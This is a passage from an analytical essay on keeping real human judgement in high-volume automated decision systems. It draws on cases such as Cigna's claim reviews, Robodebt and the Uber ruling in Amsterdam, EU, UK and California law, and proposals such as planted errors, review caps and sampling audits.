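Cigna disputes ProPublica's account. It says the software is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and helps it pay for routine, inexpensive tests faster. It also points out that patients have already been treated by the time it reviews these claims. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that the software withholds care, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

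The software did not learn its list of diagnoses, and people at Cigna could read the list and change it, so this is not the kind of gap Matthias describes. If ProPublica's figures are right, the individual rejections fit Romanchuk and Bondar's definition much better. The doctors had the authority to reject a claim but no time to understand it, and nobody else had examined it either.

Cigna could have employed more doctors or paid the doubtful claims. The people who organised the work could see how many claims each doctor handled, so they could have known that careful review was impossible. The doctors share some responsibility because they signed knowing they had not read the files, and a doctor's signature implies a medical opinion. They have not become a moral crumple zone, because the press coverage and lawsuits have mostly targeted the company.

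Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims but let others proceed. One of the surviving claims was that Cigna had broken the terms of its health plans, which said a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. A judge at that stage assumes the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling did not settle how the doctors had worked.

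### Robodebt: debts without a reviewer

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed many human checks. Before it began, welfare staff treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate, and they could ask employers for payslips. From 2016, people received automated requests to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system divided their yearly income evenly across 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt. In many cases no staff member looked at the calculation.

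The averaging was wrong for anyone whose income varied. Suppose someone earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits:

| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $500 | $500 |

This person reported their income honestly, but the averaged figures make it look as if they hid $500 a fortnight while on benefits.

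The scheme fails the tracking condition if the relevant reasons are those in the law, which based benefits on what people earned each fortnight. The system tracked the government's wish to save money quite well, at least until the refunds, but the law is the better standard here because officials had no right to collect money that people did not owe.

Tracing was possible too, though it took a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence. The commission reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averaged income in this way was not consistent with the law. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding.

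Robodebt raised many debts that nobody had examined, so there was often no reviewer to blame. But people had designed the scheme, approved it and continued it despite warnings, and the calculation was simple enough for all of them to understand. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence that senior people can remain responsible when nobody reviews individual cases. It is weaker evidence about systems whose behaviour even their designers can't predict.

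Being responsible did not mean that these people faced serious consequences. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not penalise those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025.

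The victims did better in court. In 2021 a federal judge approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had already agreed to refund what it had collected, and the settlement added $112 million. The victims sought more after the royal commission uncovered further evidence of what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to the court's approval. The money comes from taxpayers, not from the ministers and officials who ran the scheme.

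## Do laws that require a human decision-maker keep decisions with people?

Robodebt's victims received compensation years after the scheme charged them for debts they did not owe. Several laws try to prevent such harm by requiring a person to take part before a decision takes effect, or to review it if someone objects. These laws help only if that person examines the case, and none of the main rules sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload.

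### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

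Because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by software, an organisation can easily avoid it by hiring someone to approve whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in 2018 with guidelines that count a person's involvement only if it is more than a token gesture and the person has the authority and competence to change the decision.

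Another way round these laws is to split the decision between two companies. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the CJEU, the EU's highest court. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the details secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case saw that, on this account, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

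The CJEU ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (quoted by the law firm Michalsons). According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the CJEU relied on the German court's description that, in practice, a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. The German court then had to decide whether national law permitted the scoring.

The ruling makes it harder to disguise an automated decision by having someone else sign it. However, it does not specify how often a lender must depart from the score to avoid drawing "strongly" on it. Its test is also how much the lender depends on the score, not how carefully anyone reviews the application, so a loan officer who reads every file and nearly always agrees with an accurate score might look the same as one who reads nothing.

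Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine how much advisers relied on the estimates.

Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025. But an early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the idea, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council agreed its position on the wider package in October 2026. The EU's institutions will negotiate with each other next, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

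### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act covers systems that advise people as well as those that decide alone. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it "in a safe state". The organisation using the system must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

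These requirements deal reasonably well with information and authority, but not with the number of cases a person must review. A welfare office could give an adviser good training, a clear interface and full power to overrule the system, then assign them 400 cases an hour. A court might decide that oversight under those conditions is not effective, or that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) also criticises the Act for lacking rules on how organisations should run oversight and how long it should last.

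Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not prevent it. In the coding experiment, participants left most of the silent defects in place despite a warning about the automatic check.

The most demanding provision covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate, and in these settings someone could lose their freedom because of a false match.

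None of this applies yet. Article 14 was due to take effect in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities among the reasons. The new dates are in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments:

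| System | Date Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030, at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the requirement, provided it leaves the design largely unchanged. Legislators had good reason not to enforce rules before anyone knew how to comply with them, but the delay is a clear case of institutions changing more slowly than technology. The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep old systems in use.

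The amendments also weakened a general duty to make sure staff understand AI. Organisations must now "take measures to support" that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The stricter wording about overseers' competence remains.

McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody explains how companies should comply with the oversight requirement or how anyone will enforce it. This is slightly overstated, because the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on these articles. The usefulness of the oversight requirement will depend heavily on whether those guidelines address caseloads.

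### Britain and California define involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to predict or assess someone's behaviour or circumstances. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

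This definition is harder to satisfy by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them, but the same Act requires a human decision-maker less often. Organisations no longer need one of the three European exceptions for most automated decisions, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. For many decisions, British law now lets a system decide first, provided the organisation tells the people affected, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention afterwards if they ask.

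California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test. From January 1, 2027, its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A person's involvement counts only if that person:

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
- reviews the output and any other relevant information
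- has the authority to make or change the decision

This test is close to human judgement as defined at the beginning. A business whose reviewers pass it does not have to warn people about the technology or, in many cases, let them opt out. That gives businesses a reason to claim that their reviewers do all three things the test requires, so the regulator will need a way to check.

A separate Californian law, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of whoever requested the treatment. A doctor could not consider all this in the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported at Cigna. However, the law sets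 no minimum review time, and state insurance law generally cannot regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work.

The insurers' law is also deliberately one-sided, since it restricts the use of software for refusing care but not for approving it. An insurer can automate approvals and reserve its doctors' time for possible refusals, which could harm patients.

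### Twelve assumptions about the person in charge

Drafting a better definition doesn't make a reviewer capable of meeting it. The EDPS lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight and illustrates each with a case:

| Assumption | What happened instead |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
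| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker failed to recognise heart attacks |
| Automated advice doesn't affect people's judgement | Radiologists accepted wrong ratings of mammograms |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a score predicting reoffending |
| The overseer has authority | An advisory group had no power over the 2020 algorithm for grading school exams in England |
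| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override automatic controls before two fatal crashes |
| The overseer has the practical means to intervene | Polish employment advisers had too many cases and no clear guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with simple explanations |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's flawed advice on cancer treatment |
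| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in how to use a domestic violence score |
| Overseers are able to do it | Uber's test driver was not watching the road |
| Overseers want what their role requires | Robodebt staff put throughput ahead of accuracy |

These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Some also fit less well than others, such as that of the exam advisers, who were consulted about a method and did not review individual students' grades.

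The belief that supervision stops a decision from being automated matters most for the law, because Article 22 depends on it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is operating on its own and to protect people accordingly. This presumption has much in common with the SCHUFA ruling, though the EDPS doesn't offer it as an interpretation of the law. The presumption would also remove the advantage of adding a reviewer who merely agrees with the system.

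### Green's case against human oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and raised two objections. The first is that there is little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. They often follow a system's bad advice, and when they overrule it, they may do so wrongly or unfairly.

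Green's second objection is that such rules can make a bad system acceptable. A government that could not defend an inaccurate or biased algorithm may win approval for it by promising that an official will make the final decision. If the system then causes harm, that official may become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a reoffending score even though the company that made it kept the formula secret. The court required warnings about the score's weaknesses and said that it must not determine the sentence, so the safeguard depended on judges giving the score the right weight.

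The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service that supports the first objection. About 1,400 professionals took part in trials on hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

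Workers on the Allegheny County hotline, however, noticed many of the faulty risk scores, which counts against any general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. It does not count against Green's proposal that an agency should show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. Under his proposal, the public should then be able to review and approve the agency's case. Allegheny County might well have passed this test, while Robodebt would probably have failed.

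The drawback is that officials would need evidence about a system they had not yet used. Laboratory trials may mislead them, and a pilot exposes real people to mistakes. The proposal could also keep a bad manual process going for years, because nobody has to prove that existing human decisions are accurate. An agency should therefore compare the new arrangement with the one it would replace rather than with perfect oversight.

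### What a human requirement can do without improving accuracy

Someone could accept that reviewers catch few errors and still defend these laws. Corrêa and colleagues point out that human oversight also gives affected people someone who must answer for the decision, and allows for circumstances that the system doesn't consider. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and discovers a learning disability or a difficult situation at home. A program that applied the same standard to everyone might have graded the student's work correctly and still treated the student unfairly.

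Requiring a person also slows decisions down, which can be useful. Suppose a doctor costs an insurer $150 an hour. A ten-minute review costs $25, so the insurer has little reason to look for grounds to reject a $20 claim. A 1.2-second review costs five cents, so rejecting almost any claim is worthwhile. A duty to actually examine each refusal therefore limits how many refusals an organisation can afford, even if the reviewer never disagrees with the software.

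This is a good reply to Green's first objection, but only if someone actually reviews the case. A doctor who has not opened the file can't explain the refusal or notice unusual circumstances, and hardly slows the process down. The reply also doesn't answer the second objection, since a sympathetic official may make a bad system easier to defend.

A right of appeal still allows a machine to make the original decision, with a person reviewing it only if somebody complains, but many people never complain. The health research organisation KFF found that patients with insurance from the American federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, although insurers reversed about 44 per cent of the denials that were appealed. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, so this doesn't mean that 44 per cent of all denials were wrong. But the figures suggest that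 moving human review to the appeal stage, as Britain has largely done, leaves many mistakes in place.

### What could a regulator measure?

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer rejects the machine's proposal. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, according to the EDPS. This could mean that officers checked carefully and found the system usually right, or that they rarely checked.

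A low override rate proves nothing by itself. Consider two offices that each handle 1,000 cases, and assume that neither ever rejects a correct proposal:

| | Accurate machine, careful reviewers | Poor machine, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals the reviewers reject | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors that get through | 0 | 180 |
| Expected catches among 100 similar planted errors | 100 | 10 |

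The override rate depends on both the machine's accuracy and the reviewers' attention, so a regulator can't work out either from the rate alone. Even a high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are paying attention, because they might be rejecting good proposals.

Planting errors makes it possible to tell the two apart. Airports already do this with luggage screeners, adding images of weapons to real X-rays and telling the screeners immediately whether they spotted them. A regulator could require similar tests for loan or benefit decisions, with a safeguard to stop planted cases from affecting real people.

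The test needs a fair number of cases. If reviewers catch eight of ten planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 71 to 87 per cent. The test also needs cases with a clearly wrong answer, such as a file containing another person's income, so it can't show whether an official was right to believe an applicant's explanation.

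The time a reviewer spends on each case is easier to record and works best for detecting the worst abuses. Reading a 1,500-word file takes about six minutes, so a reviewer who approves it after ten seconds cannot have read it all. A long time is much weaker evidence of a full reading, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. A person's name on a decision also doesn't prove that the person made it. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who assessed answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the work.

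Authority to refuse is harder to quantify. An inspector could compare the written rules with staff targets, ask what happened to people who overruled the system, and interview them without their managers. In Poland, this would have exposed the managers who obstructed overrides.

The best single measure is probably the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, used alongside time records that show whether they work the same way on ordinary days. Neither is much use if reviewers can spot a mistake but fear the consequences of correcting it.

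### A symbolic act in Amsterdam

Courts and regulators have rarely found that a human reviewer was only there for show. The clearest case in which one did is an April 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had reviewed the cases after software flagged the drivers. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human review was only for show.

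The appeal court concluded that the human involvement in Uber's decisions amounted to little more than a "purely symbolic act", so Article 22 applied. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and it had not given the drivers a hearing.

Regulators find it easier to act when a company has no reviewer than when it has one who does nothing. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million, in part because it had not given riders a proper way to get a person to look at automated decisions about them. Proving that a reviewer does nothing requires access to the reviewer's records, which usually belong to the company. The Amsterdam court dealt with this by expecting Uber to prove that its review was real, which the drivers could never have disproved from outside the company.

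## How can decision rights be kept with people in a high-volume system?

The Amsterdam court could insist on a real reviewer because its case involved only a few drivers. An organisation that handles thousands of cases a day has to choose which decisions people will make, then arrange the work so that people can make them.

A hypothetical fraud protection agency receives 12,000 reports a day from banks about payments that customers may have been tricked into making. The agency can let a payment through, hold it for a day or freeze the account. Software scores each report and proposes one of these actions.

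### Which decisions should people keep?

The clearest reason to reserve a decision for a person is that nobody can undo it. Money sent abroad to a swindler rarely comes back, whereas a reviewer can lift a freeze within hours. Wrongly letting a payment through is therefore usually harder to reverse than wrongly freezing one, even though it looks like doing nothing. If the agency reserved only freezes for its staff, the software would still decide which payments to let through.

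People also need to settle questions about values, such as how many honest customers the agency may inconvenience to stop one theft. Data can show how many thefts each threshold would catch, but reasonable people will still disagree about which threshold is right. Because the threshold applies to every case, someone senior should set it, not the person reading through thousands of reports.

Someone whose account an agency froze on the day of a house purchase deserves an explanation from a person who can change the decision, because software can list reasons but can't be held responsible for them.

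Each reserved decision uses up reviewers' time, so reserving everything would bring back nominal review.

### What if the machine is more accurate?

Some people would let either the person or the machine decide, depending on which makes fewer mistakes, and a good deal of evidence supports them. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with those of a formula. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that tested job applicants, and reported in 2018 that managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

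The psychologist Paul Meehl, who made this kind of comparison famous in the 1950s, also described the standard exception. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. However, people tend to see such exceptions where there are none.

Keeping a decision with people can therefore lead to worse outcomes. Using a simulation, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that using an algorithm to decide which defendants to jail before trial in New York City could have reduced the number jailed by up to 42 per cent, with no rise in missed court dates. The result also depends on the goal set by law. New York told judges to consider only whether defendants would return to court, while other states also let them consider danger to the public, and more accurate predictions can't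 settle which law is better.

Naito also replies that in high-stakes work the number of serious failures matters more than the rate, and that volume may grow faster than accuracy improves. This is a good reason to limit volume, but not to prefer a person, who would make even more mistakes with the same number of cases.

Suppose software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and people are wrong in 4 per cent. Reserving 1,000 decisions for people then causes 20 extra mistakes. I would not accept those extra mistakes for decisions about day-long holds on payments. I find the choice much harder for decisions about taking children from their parents, partly because parents can argue with a person before the children are taken, and may know an important fact that is missing from the software's data.

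The case for letting software decide is strongest when people agree on the aim, the data include the relevant facts, the outcome is soon known and someone can correct mistakes. Small payments come fairly close to meeting these conditions, although money paid in error may not be recoverable.

### Sorting cases by what a mistake would cost

Reviewers who can't read everything should spend their time where a mistake would do the most damage. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, reported by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, tested a related idea. Normally two radiologists read every X-ray. In the trial, software scored each woman's X-rays from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. Radiologists found 244 cancers among about 40,000 women, compared with 203 in a group of the same size with ordinary screening.

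The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the extra cancers found can't all be attributed to sorting, and some might never have caused harm. But a person still looked at every woman's X-rays, whereas most sorting systems don't have a person review every case.

The Swedish software sorted cases by how likely cancer was. An institution also has to consider how bad a mistake would be. A report with a 1 per cent chance of fraud may need human review if it concerns someone's life savings, while one with a 30 per cent chance may not if it concerns $20. If people see only the cases the software scores as uncertain, they will miss its high-confidence errors.

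People will also exploit any published threshold. If no one reads reports about payments under $1,000, swindlers will request several payments of $990. The agency should therefore add up each customer's payments over a month.

### Automating only decisions in a person's favour

One design lets software approve cases but leaves refusals to people. Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used software that can approve the eligibility part of a routine visitor-visa application but can't refuse one. Officers decide the rest. Applicants get a faster answer, and officers have more time for difficult applications.

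Officers may come to suspect every applicant the software didn't approve, even though it may have sent them an application only because the applicant's work history is unusual. Mixing some randomly chosen routine applications in with these, without labelling them, could help officers guard against this.

The design also assumes that a favourable decision harms nobody else. This is roughly true of a small tax refund. A patent helps the applicant but restricts competitors, and closing a child-neglect report may please the parents and leave the child in danger. The fraud agency can't use the design at all, because allowing a payment that a customer asked for looks favourable but is also what the swindlers want.

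### Requiring approval or allowing a veto

Under an approval rule, a decision takes effect only after a person agrees, while under a veto rule it takes effect unless someone objects. The two rules work much the same way when reviewers have time for every case. But if software makes 1,000 proposals a day and reviewers can read only 200, the other 800 wait under an approval rule and take effect unread under a veto rule.

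Defaults can strongly affect decisions even when people have time to choose. In a 2003 online experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, 82 per cent of participants agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt out, and 42 per cent when they had to opt in. These were private choices, not professional reviews, so the experiment is better evidence for the general point than for the size of the effect in an office.

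An institution should therefore decide which outcome it wants when nobody has reviewed a case. Since 2014, many kinds of application in France have counted as accepted if the authority does not reply within two months. There are many exceptions, but the principle makes the authority bear the consequences of its delay. The fraud agency could similarly let every freeze lapse after three days unless a second reviewer renews it.

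Approval fails when the queue grows and managers push staff to clear it, so reviewers approve cases without examining them. When a veto fails, it is harder to notice, because work continues and there is no visible queue. A veto also requires enough time between the proposal and its effect for someone to read the case.

### Giving reviewers their own evidence

The hotline workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores because they had heard the call and could open the records. The fraud agency could copy this by having a reviewer phone the customer before freezing an account. The customer may explain that the unusual payment is for a daughter's wedding, which no transaction record would show.

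Evidence from outside the system takes longer to collect and can also be wrong. Scammers, for example, often coach their victims to lie to the bank. Institutions can also mistake the system's own output for independent evidence. A case summary written by the software that produced the score will probably leave out whatever the score left out, so reviewers need the original records.

### Protecting time per case

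*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes a workshop study in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every answer, but found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades. Some chose the answers that were easiest and most enjoyable to mark, which is understandable but leaves students with messy answers the least protected.

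The study recorded how four groups of three people worked and felt, but not how many errors they caught. Still, an institution that gives people 15 seconds per case should expect them to invent their own way of sampling, and it would do better to choose a method for them.

The alternative is to fix the time spent on review and let that determine how many cases are reviewed. Naito suggests capping reviewers' total hours, for instance at 100 a week, and carrying unfinished work over. If cases are harder than expected, reviewers finish fewer rather than speeding up. Naito proves that such a cap protects reviewers however much work arrives. Applicants may still face long waits, because the backlog grows without limit if more work keeps coming in than the cap allows.

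The best evidence for legal workload limits comes from nursing. In 2016 Queensland set minimum numbers of nurses for wards in 27 public hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues reported in 2021 that patients' odds of dying in those hospitals fell by 11 per cent over two years, with no significant change in 28 other hospitals. Nurses do far more than review decisions, so the size of the effect won't carry over to people who only review them. But the study shows that a government can limit workloads by law and that the limit can do some good.

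A minimum time per case is easier to evade than a cap on total work, because reviewers under pressure can open a file and wait until the time has passed.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors may help reviewers stay alert, as well as measuring how many mistakes they catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept misses down after targets became rare again.

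This matters more as software improves. If it gets one case in 1,000 wrong, a reviewer may go days without seeing a mistake, and will probably be bad at spotting the next one.

But planted errors don't reliably teach people. Many companies send staff fake phishing emails and give a lesson to anyone who clicks. Grant Ho and colleagues studied about 19,500 employees at an American hospital system for eight months and reported in 2025 that trained staff failed these tests only 1.7 per cent less often than untrained staff.

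Naito would use planted errors to decide how much work reviewers can handle. An institution would plot reviewers' error rates against daily workload, keep the workload below the point where those rates start to rise, and plant errors now and then to check that this point hasn't moved. Nobody has tested the whole arrangement, but most offices already have the records they would need to start.

If the fraud agency planted ten errors a day among its 37 reviewers, it would have about 200 results in a month. That is enough to judge the office as a whole, but each reviewer would have only five or six results, which is far too few to judge them individually. Managers who used the results to punish people would mostly be punishing bad luck, and would give staff a good reason to warn each other about the planted errors.

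### What a sample can show

The agency's software lets 10,000 payments through each day without anyone reading the report. Suppose staff pick 300 of these dismissed reports at random, examine them fully and find none wrong. If the software were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

The error rate is therefore probably below 1 per cent. A handy rule is that after n clean checks, the rate is probably below 3/n. But 1 per cent of 10,000 is 100 people a day:

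| Clean checks | Error rate probably below | Wrong dismissals a day could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The sample in the last row would require reading three full days' worth of dismissals. Even the best sample identifies the people the software got wrong only if they are in it. Sampling is a way to govern a system, but it doesn't give anyone outside the sample a human judgement of their own case.

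The calculation also assumes that the checkers catch every mistake. If tests with planted errors show that they catch only 60 per cent, finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 1.7 per cent, or 167 people a day.

The software's average error rate can also be low even when it treats one group badly. Suppose 2 per cent of dismissals concern customers who speak little of the national language. A sample of 300 dismissals will include about six of these customers. The software could be wrong about 39 per cent of the group, or 78 people a day, and there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all six checks found no errors. The agency would need a separate sample of 300 from this group to rule that out.

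### Making someone answerable for the whole batch

In the European Union, a specialist called a Qualified Person must certify every batch of medicine before the maker can sell it. They check the production records and test results rather than inspecting each tablet, and can refuse to release the batch.

In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026) proposes supervising AI in much the same way. Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, compares human review of every decision to the 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each motor vehicle. He wants authority and competence to belong to the oversight system as a whole, with testing, monitoring and automatic halts to catch repeated errors. He would keep a person involved only in the small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

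Palmer quotes the Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection authorities, which takes the opposing view that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after a decision has harmed them. Each position makes sense in different cases. A wrongly held payment needs to be corrected quickly, and human review before the hold would add little. But even excellent monitoring doesn't help a customer who has already lost a pension to a swindler.

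The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because customers have much less in common than tablets in a batch. The tablets come from the same mixture, so a few of them are good evidence about the rest. A person who approves decisions about ten thousand customers is relying on samples that may have missed a group.

Holding someone responsible for a system works only if that person can change it. Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to name a senior manager for each important area, and can penalise managers who fail to take reasonable steps. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. He had been in a position to act. A named manager without control over staffing, thresholds or the off switch would take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

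An owner's power is also limited to their own organisation. As Reid and colleagues point out, a company can govern every agent in its own system, but once its agents deal with other companies' agents, some of the controls belong to somebody else. The fraud agency can switch off its own software but not a bank's.

### Limiting what comes in

All these designs become harder to run as more cases arrive. Naito, whose model predicts that a compounding workload will outgrow steady hiring, proposes limiting intake without judging the content of any submission. Judging it would take up reviewers' time or hand the decision to AI.

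The first part of the proposal is a score for how much work a submission will cause. Staff count features such as a patent application's claims, pages and references, and divide each count by the median for older applications. These ratios, x, go into a formula with weights, w:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

If all the weights are 1, an application with three times the usual number of claims, twice the usual length and half the usual references scores 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The short reference list counts as 1, not 0.5, so applicants can't use it to offset the extra claims.

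The second part is the cap on reviewers' hours. The third is a slower route for submissions that score above a threshold or exceed a person's allowance. In Naito's example, the applicant shows identification at an office, waits there for some hours and shows it again before receiving a code that admits only that submission. With a threshold of 2 and a base wait of two hours, the application above would take six hours. Someone with 100,000 AI-written applications would have to wait 100,000 times.

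Naito chose time over money because rich applicants could easily pay a fee that would exclude everyone else. But waiting is hard on people who are disabled, live far away or can't take a day off, and a company can pay others to wait. If an application is worth about 330 hours of a hired waiter's pay and scores twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the company. Naito doesn't recommend the waiting office as it stands, and offers it only to prove that a route can meet all the requirements at once.

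In Naito's simulation, the score and a limit on submissions together delayed overload by a median of three years. If applicants learned to game the score within about six years, the benefit disappeared in most runs. They probably would learn, since language models can now routinely shorten a document without losing its scope. When the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants adapted by filing fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection. The simple limit per verified person held up better in the simulation, because it slows growth. Such limits can fail when challenged in court, though. The US patent office adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it two years later after a legal challenge.

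The archive arXiv has gone furthest in limiting submissions per person. Everyone is limited to two papers a month and three active at once. According to Avasthi, rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a small share of authors were using up moderators' time with poor papers and delaying other people's by days or weeks. Moderators could already restrict such authors at their discretion, whereas the limits apply to everyone. Fixed rules are harder to apply unfairly, but they restrict productive researchers who had caused no trouble.

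The limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out a reasonable rate.

Other restrictions have different drawbacks. SocArXiv, a similar archive for social science, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026). This quickly eased the pressure on moderators, but it turned away good papers because of their subject. In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented references. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could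 enforce it at scale. Someone still has to check for invented references, which takes up the time the ban was supposed to save.

### Using software to check software

An automated check costs little, applies the same standard at all hours and can cover every case rather than only a sample. Palmer would have a different model do the checking, so that a system doesn't check its own output.

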